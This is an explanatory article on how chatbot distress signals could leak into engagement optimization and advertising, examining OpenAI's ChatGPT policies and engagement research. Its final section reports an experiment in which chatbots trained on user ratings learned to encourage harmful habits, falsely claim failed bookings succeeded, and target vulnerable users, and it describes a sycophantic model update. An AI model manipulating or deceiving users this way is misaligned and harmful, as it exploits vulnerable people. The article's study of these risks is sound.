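# Keeping user wellbeing and distress signals out of engagement optimization in AI products

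## What distress signals are and how they can reach engagement systems

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks, while companion chatbots such as Replika are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. People confide in both kinds, and some say that they want to die or that they talk to no one but the chatbot. Operators therefore run systems to detect such messages. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* counts nearly a dozen US states whose recent laws require this of companion chatbots.

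A distress signal is any data, stated by the user or inferred by a system, indicating that the user is in crisis, unwell or emotionally vulnerable. The companies that collect these signals also practise engagement optimization, which means tuning a product through training, ranking or experiments to increase use, return visits or time spent. Some also sell advertising. The worry is that a company will use data it gathered to protect people to keep them using the product or to sell to them. Outsiders can rarely check whether a given company does this, but several companies have published enough about the systems involved to show how it could happen.

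### How a chatbot detects distress

The most straightforward detector is a crisis classifier, a model that scores messages or conversations for suicide, self-harm or similar acute risk. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs one on Claude.ai. This small AI model scans active conversations, and when it flags one, a banner appears pointing to helplines and trained people to chat with. Under Anthropic's written protocol, the system also deliberately looks for users who want to help somebody else in distress and for fiction with heavy themes of suicide. A flag therefore means only that helpline details might be useful at that point, and the user may not be suicidal.

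*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage risk classifier in Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. The first model flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model checks what was flagged. If a risk is confirmed, Ash shows a banner and enters a "risk mitigation mode" for at most five turns, during which its replies are monitored more closely.

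Developers also train the chat model itself to detect distress and respond to it. In Ash, the chat model and the classifier run independently and catch different things. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to it. Later messages that used only the code did not trigger the classifier, but the chat model recognised them and offered crisis resources. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed, and the chat model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. (Four of the six authors work for Slingshot.) When the chat model responds this way, it leaves a reply with a hotline number in the transcript, which anyone who can search the transcripts can find, even though no label is stored in a database.

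A vulnerability flag is a stored label saying that a user or conversation was judged to be at risk. Ash's special mode ends within five turns, but Slingshot would create such a flag if it saved the judgment behind that mode to the user's account. OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT are a similar kind of record. Keeping a flag can be useful because a person who is explicit about their distress one day may be vague a few days later. The law also gives operators a reason to keep data. Hanson notes that most of the state laws require operators to report aggregate referral figures, and argues that detection in practice means retaining sensitive health data. A simple count would meet the reporting requirement without identifying anyone, but an operator who wants to check the count later will be tempted to keep more.

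The last kind of distress signal comes from memory, a feature built for personalization rather than safety, so the information starts out on the product side of the company. ChatGPT saves short notes about its users to draw on in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 such notes from 80 users and found that 96% were created without the user asking. About half (52%) held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found much the same among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and also found that passing symptoms turned into lasting diagnostic traits. Both studies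 identified user requests by searching for phrases like "remember this", which will miss some requests, but hardly enough to change the finding that most notes were unprompted.

Distress signals have only a few protective uses. A company can use them to show crisis resources, move the conversation to a safer model, alert a human reviewer (as in the Ash audit), or measure and correct its model's replies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had begun routing conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently. None of these uses requires the growth or advertising team to see the signal.

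### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimates of how common these conversations are. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fell into more than one group. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

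Take a service with 1,000,000 weekly users and the 0.15% rate, so 1,500 people at risk. Give it a detector with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of those at risk) and 99% specificity (it correctly passes over 99% of everybody else). One week then looks like this:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

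Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. The detector is fairly good. It catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, but the rest are such a large group that most flags are false. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

When distress is rare, many of a detector's flags can be wrong. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians label 600 random conversations from Ash, a mental health app, and six (1%) contained suicidal or self-harm content. The language model they used for auditing caught all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so 6 of its 11 flags were right. If the prevalence were 0.15%, the same error rates would leave about 15% of flags right. In an earlier batch, the team sent clinicians anything the model flagged at least once in four runs,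 but had to raise the threshold because there were more false alarms than the clinicians could review.

A developer can get fewer false alarms by missing more people in crisis. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. It missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms. On the same messages, OpenAI's general moderation model raised one false alarm but missed 523 crises. The Verily filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9% on a second dataset, so the 99% in the worked example may be too high.

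Most entries in a store of flags describe people who were not at risk, such as novelists, worried friends and people who joke darkly. If another system copies one of these entries as "suicidal", it records a false and damaging statement about that person's health. Old flags also accumulate. If errors were random, a 1% weekly false-flag rate would put at least one false flag on about 41% of the users who stayed for a year. The real share would be lower because the same people, such as the novelist, trigger the detector every week, but it would keep growing as long as nobody deletes anything. A user without a flag may still be at risk, as the 150 missed people were.

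The store could still be used to exploit users. A flagged user in the example is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as an average one. The flag is far too unreliable to judge any one person, but flagged users would make a very effective marketing segment. A clinician has to care about each wrong flag, whereas a system that picks whom to notify or advertise to only needs the group to respond better on average.

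### How engagement optimization works

It begins with a metric. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they define two. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engaged in period $d$ of a test and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be that user's total engagement over the whole test. With $n$ users and a set $D$ of periods,

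$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\#\{i : S_i > 0\}}.$$

Breadth measures how many people use a product and how often, while depth measures how much they do when they use it. Retention, a related measure, is the share of users who come back after a set period. Day-30 retention, for instance, is the share who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

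Developers can't train a model directly on such a metric, because it only exists after thousands of people have used the product for a week. Instead, they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how engaging a single reply is. Meta's reward model takes the candidate reply, the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history as input.

The reward model is trained on labelled examples. Most of Meta's came from annotators who compared alternative replies and ranked them by how engaging they were. Others came from users' behaviour. Meta tried five behavioural signals for choosing training examples and ended up relying on two, whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user reacted with a thumbs-up. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had used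 a cruder version at the companion app Chai. In the simplest setting, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all.

Next the chat model generates several replies to a real prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers train the chat model to produce replies like the high-scoring ones. Chai skipped this training and showed the user the highest-scoring reply.

The last step is an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one. Meta typically gave each group 10% of traffic and compared them over seven days. Seven of eight new versions beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Chai reported conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. A/B test results usually determine what ships, and they can override the reward model's scores. One Meta version scored extremely well with the reward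 model but lowered depth by 2.9% among real users.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for. It also says it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. That is a retention metric, even if OpenAI tracks it because people return to useful products.

### The routes from one to the other

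There are six routes by which distress can reach this machinery, and only some of them involve a flag. The scenarios below are invented.

The crudest route is direct input. A model that ranks content or times notifications uses a table of data about each user, which can include a vulnerability flag. To improve a notification model, an engineer at a companion app might give it every field in that table. If flagged users tend to open messages at two in the morning, the model will send them more messages at that hour, even though nobody decided to target them. Meta runs safety classifiers on the traffic from which it draws training data, but Nie and colleagues describe them as a filter that keeps material out, and report no use of the classifiers' scores to raise engagement.

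Shared logs and memory carry the content of a distress signal without the label that marks it as distress. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, says the system lets conversations start from shared context. In a hypothetical app with memory, a user mentions a panic attack once, in March, and the app records an anxiety disorder. In June, another team builds a home screen that suggests conversation openers from memory, and the opener about anxiety gets the most taps.

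Distress can affect a training reward even when the system keeps no record of the person. Suppose a reply is labelled a success if the user is still chatting ten minutes later, and a user writes at midnight that they can't go on. If the reply urges them to phone a helpline and they leave to do so, it is labelled a failure. If it asks them to stay and they write for another hour, it is labelled a success. Safety filters may remove such conversations before training, but only the ones they catch. Rewarding user approval can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which helped to weaken the main reward signal. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. As far as OpenAI's account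 shows, that training did not use distress flags, and the reward did harm without them. In one experiment with simulated users, a model trained on ratings learned to single out the vulnerable ones.

Advertising can carry a distress signal outside the company. OpenAI argues that relevant options have real value "when people are close to a decision". Someone who writes that they haven't slept since their divorce may be in that position. An ad system that matches ads to the conversation's topic could show them a sleep remedy and an online therapist. If they click, the advertiser learns something about their state of mind that they told only to a chatbot.

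In product experiments, distress affects which features a team releases. Suppose a team tests a feature that ends long late-night conversations by suggesting a call to a friend. Users who get it return 2% less often the following week, so the team drops it without finding out whether the people it was for slept better. The New York Times' reporting on the ChatGPT model from the same spring describes a similar pressure. According to the summary in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, and the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers felt the model was slightly off, and that the company made the wrong call by launching it because of positive signals from users. Completely separating distress signals from engagement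 optimization is complicated, because learning whether a feature hurts vulnerable users requires breaking the results down by vulnerability, and the same breakdown would show which features retain those users best.

The sixth route is through proxies, which are other data, such as late-night use or wording, from which a system can infer distress. Deleting every distress flag doesn't close this route. Suppose a companion app erases its crisis flags each night and bars its growth team from seeing them. Its ranking model still receives the hour of each session and the length and text of each message. The model learns that users who write at length at 3 a.m. reply to clingy messages, so it sends them clingy messages. No one has labelled these users as distressed, so a rule about who may read the flags doesn't apply. Reward models like Meta's take in the conversation history, so proxies are available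 to them by default. This seems the hardest route to close, because closing it means restricting what the optimizer learns from ordinary conversation.

### Protecting a user and keeping a user

The same stored flag can trigger a helpline banner or a warmer reply that is more likely to keep the user chatting. The two uses differ in what the company counts as success. Protection has worked if the user is safer, even if they have closed the app to talk to somebody else. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reflects this standard in its recommendations for state law. It recommends that chatbots respond to signs of risk by reducing the intensity of engagement and handing the user over to human support, and that companies not use people's data for advertising or targeting at all. European data law addresses the issue through purpose limitation, which bars companies from using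 data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one.

Protecting wellbeing and increasing engagement conflict most directly over emotional attachment. OpenAI's safety categories include users' exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships. On a retention chart, these users look like the product's most satisfied customers, and a change that helps them see more of their friends will probably show up as a drop in retention.

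Some features are hard to classify as either care or engagement optimization. A message the morning after a crisis, asking how the user is doing, may be good care, but it is also a notification that many people will open. Its wording won't show which purpose it serves. It would help to know who in the company sees the open rate, and whether the company would keep sending the messages if they made people use the app less.

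## ChatGPT: distress detection and advertising in one product

OpenAI has built several systems into ChatGPT to detect when a user is in danger. Since February 2026, it has also shown ads in ChatGPT to adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. It has published a fair amount about the detection systems and about the ads, but much less about what information passes between them.

### What happens to a distressed message

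The chat model is the first to respond to a user in distress. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, to answer with empathy and to direct people to help, such as the 988 hotline in the US or Samaritans in the UK. Classifiers also block replies that break the model's safety training. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the training could weaken in long conversations, so a model that gave a hotline number early on might give a harmful answer many messages later.

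OpenAI routes conversations that show acute distress to its reasoning models. This passes a judgement about the user from the system that made it to another part of the product. If distress is one of the few reasons for switching models mid-conversation, a log of which model wrote each reply unintentionally becomes a record of who was in distress.

Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name one person for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. When automated monitoring detects a conversation that may show a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, ideally within an hour. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying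 way, with no transcript.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* makes the unusually checkable promise that a conversation will not go to human review unless the user is notified. This promise covers the trusted contacts feature, and staff may read chats for other reasons. For example, when OpenAI detects plans to harm others, a separate team reviews them and may refer imminent threats to the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

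On the same help page, OpenAI says it uses the contact's details only to run the feature and keep it secure. It states no similar limit there on how it uses the judgement that the user may be suicidal.

OpenAI treats teenagers differently from adults. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not reach them, the authorities. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered an October report that these alerts had not worked. The same week, Common Sense Media found that the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material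 in millions of messages.

These failures to protect users are not evidence about the reuse of distress signals, but they matter here because the obvious fixes, more reviewers and more sensitive detectors, would expose those signals to more people and systems. OpenAI's long-term plan is to limit human access instead. In a post about its legal dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI said it would build fully automated detection and escalate only serious misuse and critical risks to a small, highly vetted team. It also said it was working on encryption that would prevent even its own staff from reading chats. That encryption would complicate choosing ads based on what people type.

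### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier conversations written by a model trained for safety reasoning. If someone describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks an innocent-looking question about medicine in a new chat on Thursday, ChatGPT can use the notes to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer.

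The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. It says it designed them to capture safety context, "not to serve as general personalization or long-term memory". Mental health professionals advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context may be relevant and how long the model should keep considering it.

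This purpose limit is useful because a product team that fed the summaries into a notification system would contradict a public statement. But OpenAI describes only what it designed the summaries for, and does not explain what would stop another system from reading them. The announcement also does not mention advertising, although an ordinary reading of "general personalization" would include it.

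The limit also covers only the summary. The original conversation normally stays in the user's history until they delete it, and ChatGPT's ordinary memory may also contain a note about the same episode. OpenAI allows other uses of both. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists suggesting conversation topics based on subjects that a user has discussed or saved in memory, and that entry makes no exception for painful subjects. Such suggestions would be similar to the invented home screen that suggested talking about anxiety, though the policy is not evidence that ChatGPT has ever done this.

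OpenAI tested the May changes on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | safe responses up 50% | up 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model) | up 39% | up 52% |

The announcement gives no starting rates, but the reported gains limit how high they could have been. If the rate of safe responses in the long self-harm cases rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, or it would have passed 100%. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, the rate can't have started above 50%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests. The tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in everyday use was presumably much lower.

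Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more for a stored record. If scores start at 1, an average of 4.34 means that at least 16% of them were below 5. If every score was a 4 or a 5, about two thirds were 4s. Many of the errors may be trivial, but wrongly recording a suicide attempt would be serious.

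None of this measures whether the summaries are kept separate from engagement and advertising systems. A summary could score 5 on both counts and still be accessible to the team that plans notifications. To show separation, OpenAI would need to publish evidence such as a list of the systems that can read the summaries, or the results of searching its advertising data for their contents.

OpenAI also tested whether the added context made everyday replies worse, and found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without it. The check is sensible because a safety feature that spoils ordinary chats probably won't last. But it also means that OpenAI weighed a safety record against what users like, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement what would have happened if users had preferred the replies without the added context.

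### What can shape an ad

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, and by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the change of course to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

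The ads usually appear below a reply, with a label. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* says advertisers can write "context hints" that describe the conversations, topics or keywords where a product may be relevant. OpenAI's system compares these hints with the conversation and selects ads by expected relevance and outcomes. Advertisers' bids also affect the ranking. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't influence its answers.

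What else the system can use depends on the user's settings, which OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes:

| Setting | What can shape the ad |
|---|---|
| Personalization on, past chats and memory on | Current chat, ad history and topics, past chats, memories |
| Personalization on, past chats and memory off | Current chat, ad history and topics |
| Personalization off | Current chat, plus basics such as general location and language |
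| Temporary Chat, or a plan without ads | No ads |

Accounts differ on how users come to receive personalized ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a prompt asking users to opt in before personalized ads begin, but doesn't name a region. The help page mentions only a setting that users can turn off at any time, and says that ads are not personalized in the European Economic Area and Switzerland for now.

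The first row is the worrying one because the private things users tell ChatGPT accumulate in memory, as Dash and colleagues found. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* counted 12,112 memories among 766 users, about 16 each, and found medications in the author's own file. The ad system also keeps a list of topics for each user, which the user can view and delete. This gives users a rare chance to check whether the list includes anything sensitive.

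OpenAI keeps ads from appearing near sensitive topics and keeps sensitive information from advertisers. Neither rule settles whether its own system may use a conversation about grief to choose an ad shown days later beside a conversation about holidays. OpenAI comes closest to answering this in its *US privacy policy* (2026), where it says it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". Read broadly, this keeps grief out of ad selection altogether, but it could also be read to allow an ad chosen because a user mentioned an illness, since the user stated the illness and the system didn't infer it.

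The rules on where ads may appear have become more detailed. The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental health distress, or a real person's vulnerability, including grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. The policy lists suicide and self-harm crises separately, among the "brand unsafe" topics that advertisers want to avoid, such as gambling and profanity. Keeping ads out of those crisis conversations therefore serves both users and advertisers. But many advertisers would willingly appear beside conversations about loneliness, so the rule protecting lonely users depends on OpenAI's restraint alone.

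Under the policy, whether ads can appear depends partly on whether a subject is central to the conversation, and a passing reference alone doesn't necessarily rule them out. If someone asks for help choosing a mattress and mentions that they haven't slept since their divorce, that remark could count as either central or passing.

OpenAI has also narrowed the exclusions since launch. In February it promised no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it removed medical, legal and financial advice from the default exclusions but kept sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that the launch post still carried the original promise. It also reported that SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, found ads on 28.69% of commercial prompts about healthcare. These were shopping-type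 queries, so the figure can't show whether ads reached anyone in distress.

In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten worry about ads much like the sleep remedy in the earlier scenario, and about ads for weight-loss programmes shown to people who discuss body image. They present these as possibilities and cite no cases. OpenAI's rules ban diet pills and health products that prey on body image or distress, but allow approved US advertisers to promote dietary supplements and consumer medical apps. An ad for a sleep supplement could therefore still appear in a chat that the system classified as ordinary.

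OpenAI also does not show ads to anyone it believes is under 18. It estimates age partly from the topics people discuss and when they typically use ChatGPT, so this exclusion too depends on inferring something from behaviour.

OpenAI also exchanges other data with outside companies. To advertise ChatGPT on other sites, it sends partners such as social networks cookie IDs and hashed email addresses, but not conversations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports WIRED's finding that this sharing was on by default in two free accounts. Advertisers, in turn, may tell OpenAI what a user bought, and a purchase of sleeping aids could serve as a proxy for distress.

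### Zoë Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI guiding safety policies and shaping how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ad test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title of her essay in The New York Times as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." (Meta, Facebook's owner, already uses people's chats with its AI to personalize ads.)

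Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* quotes her concern that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationship problems partly because they believed it had no ulterior agenda. She didn't object to ads as such, but thought that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody has the tools to understand. According to Gizmodo, she believed OpenAI was keeping its privacy promises for the time being but doubted they would last, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She proposed binding independent oversight, or putting the data under a trust with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

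Before Hitzig's essay appeared, OpenAI had said that it keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data. On its help page, OpenAI adds that it doesn't optimize for time spent and puts user trust ahead of revenue. The privacy commitments address the fear that advertisers will read people's chats, but Hitzig's argument is mostly about OpenAI, which already has the chats and can change its own rules.

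Events since then give Hitzig's argument some support. OpenAI loosened its rules on ad placement within about two months of launch and has revised its ad policies seven times since March, though most of the revisions were clarifications and the latest spells out protections for lonely and dependent users. OpenAI had also let commercial measures override an internal warning when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, though that case involved no ads. Users are unlikely to put much pressure on the company by leaving, since a Forrester survey cited by Gizmodo found that 83% would keep using the free tier with ads. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has used a distress signal to target anyone, but Hitzig argues that only the company's own promises prevent it from doing so.

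### Withholding an ad requires a signal

To keep ads out of a conversation about loneliness, some part of OpenAI's system has to detect the topic and act on the result. The protection therefore sends distress data towards advertising. It probably flags far more people than a crisis classifier does, because the ad rules also cover grief, debt and trouble at home. OpenAI has to apply these rules wherever an ad might appear.

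How much the ad system learns depends on what it records. Suppose that, of 10,000 conversations, 200 are sensitive and another 500 are unsuitable for advertisers. Suppose also that the detector makes no mistakes and OpenAI shows ads in 26% of the remaining 9,300, about the rate SE Ranking found for commercial prompts.

| What the ad system records | Conversations with this record | Share that are sensitive |
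|---|---|---|
| No ad shown | 7,582 | 2.6% |
| Blocked by the placement rules | 700 | 29% |
| Blocked as a sensitive user context | 200 | 100% |

Because only 2% of conversations are sensitive, a log entry that records just "no ad" reveals almost nothing. If the entry includes the reason, it can mark the user as vulnerable. Engineers will want the reason logged so they can find out why an ad didn't run. Even without reasons, a series of entries reveals more than a single one, for example when someone's ads stop for two weeks.

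If the sensitivity check works as a gate, it stops the process before the ad system scores anything. If its result instead goes into the model that predicts clicks, that model can learn how people in distress respond to ads. OpenAI lists placement as the "final step" of ad review, though this may only be the order of its explanation. If the check does run last, the ad system has already matched products to the sensitive conversation before the ads are blocked.

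In the narrowest flow, a component on the chat side might read only the current conversation. If the conversation is ordinary, the component would pass on a broad commercial topic, such as "mattresses". If it is sensitive, the component would pass on nothing, just as it would for a chat about politics or one with nothing to sell. The message would carry no reason or lasting user identifier, and nobody would keep a log of the decisions for each user. OpenAI could monitor the detector through daily totals and invented test conversations.

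Past chats and memories would have to stay out of advertising entirely. If the ad system could use some old conversations, OpenAI would have to mark those that show distress as off limits, and that mark would be a lasting vulnerability flag kept for advertising.

This design would make ads less relevant and make it harder for OpenAI to investigate an ad that appeared when it shouldn't have. The ad system would also have no record of past distress, so a person who was suicidal on Monday would see ads again on Thursday, as soon as they asked about something ordinary. OpenAI could prevent this by letting the ad system check for a safety summary, but then a record of an acute crisis would have an advertising use, even if the aim was to protect the person. Leaving the summaries out seems better, since most of these later ads would do little harm, while a lasting link between crisis records and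 advertising could do a great deal.

Some protections against ads don't require OpenAI to detect distress. Temporary Chats have no ads, and Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. But users have to find these options, which someone in crisis is unlikely to do.

### What OpenAI has not said

OpenAI's ad policy and help page don't reveal how close its system comes to this design, or whether it stores the placement decisions. The announcement of the safety summaries leaves out other basic facts:

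- It gives no retention period beyond "a limited time". The US privacy policy doesn't fill the gap. It lists general factors, such as the sensitivity of the data, and lets OpenAI keep some data longer for safety reasons, including Temporary Chats that it would otherwise delete within 30 days.
- It doesn't say which staff can read the summaries. OpenAI describes small teams of reviewers for Trusted Contact and for threats to others, but that doesn't tell anyone whether an engineer or a growth analyst could open a summary.
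- It doesn't say whether teams may use the summaries or other safety flags in product experiments, for instance to compare how often flagged and unflagged users return. The privacy policy allows OpenAI to use personal data to improve and develop its services, which is broad enough to cover such a comparison.

The last gap is the most important for engagement optimization, which can draw on distress signals even if no advertiser ever receives them.

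### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic attacked OpenAI's move into advertising with a Super Bowl commercial. A chatbot without ads has no ad system that could use distress signals, and its developer doesn't have to decide when to withhold ads. But the commercial doesn't set rules for handling user data, and the crisis banner on Claude.ai still depends on a judgement about the user that somebody could store or reuse.

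The two companies now also differ on how much data safety checks require. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for business customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system looks for misuse across related interactions without OpenAI's staff seeing the prompts or responses, while Anthropic now wants 30 days of logs. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the logs to catch sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Both policies concern misuse rather than distress, and OpenAI's new system doesn't cover the consumer plans where people confide in ChatGPT. Still, OpenAI evidently thinks it can connect warning signs across conversations without its staff reading them.

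In discussing Google's chatbot Gemini, Gross and van Kolfschooten quote a clause from the company's privacy policy that allows it to share "non-personally identifiable information" with partners, including advertisers. The clause covers sharing outside the company. Google runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, so it could use a distress signal commercially without sharing it with anyone.

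## An experiment in which training on user ratings singled out vulnerable users

An optimizer can learn to exploit distress without a flag that marks distressed users. The clearest evidence comes from an early experiment on small models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users, a few of whom would reward harmful advice. The chatbots learned to give harmful advice to those few and sensible advice to nearly everyone else.

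Developers have usually paid annotators to rate replies. Companies also have good reasons to train on ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up, because these are free and show what customers like. A model has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users give ratings after conversations in which they may have revealed a lot about themselves, so the model can learn which tricks work on which people.

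### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The model held a batch of conversations with simulated users.
2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and dropped the rest.
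4. They trained the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The updated model then began the next round, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. For the fourth step, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each reply, the kind of data a thumbs button produces. More common methods need comparisons between two replies to the same prompt.

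Nothing in this loop asks for manipulation. The model's replies vary at random, and training reinforces whatever earned a good rating. The researchers ran it in four settings, which they called environments:

| Environment | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use | Encouragement | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
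| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to go ahead and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Holds a strong opinion | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

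In the first runs, every simulated user was exploitable, meaning a harmful reply could get a good rating from them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

### When 2% of users are exploitable

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a gambling problem don't want it to encourage their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users were exploitable. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might keep, followed by the user's message. The notes mentioned a trait such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot if the user was exploitable, and otherwise described someone independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable,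 the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving properly with the great majority of users.

One pair of conversations, from a run in which 10% of users were exploitable, shows how precisely the model singled out vulnerable users. In both, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would get him through the week at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. The researchers then changed only his character traits, making him open to other ways of managing stress. This time the model praised him for staying clean and disputed his belief that he needed the drug.

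In these conversations, the researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. In the first version, the reasoning included the need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", though nothing in the training rewarded return visits. This is weak evidence, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, and the prompt pushed the model very hard to look for motives. Most of the reasoning justified the harmful advice as being good for the user.

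### Why targeting earns the most reward

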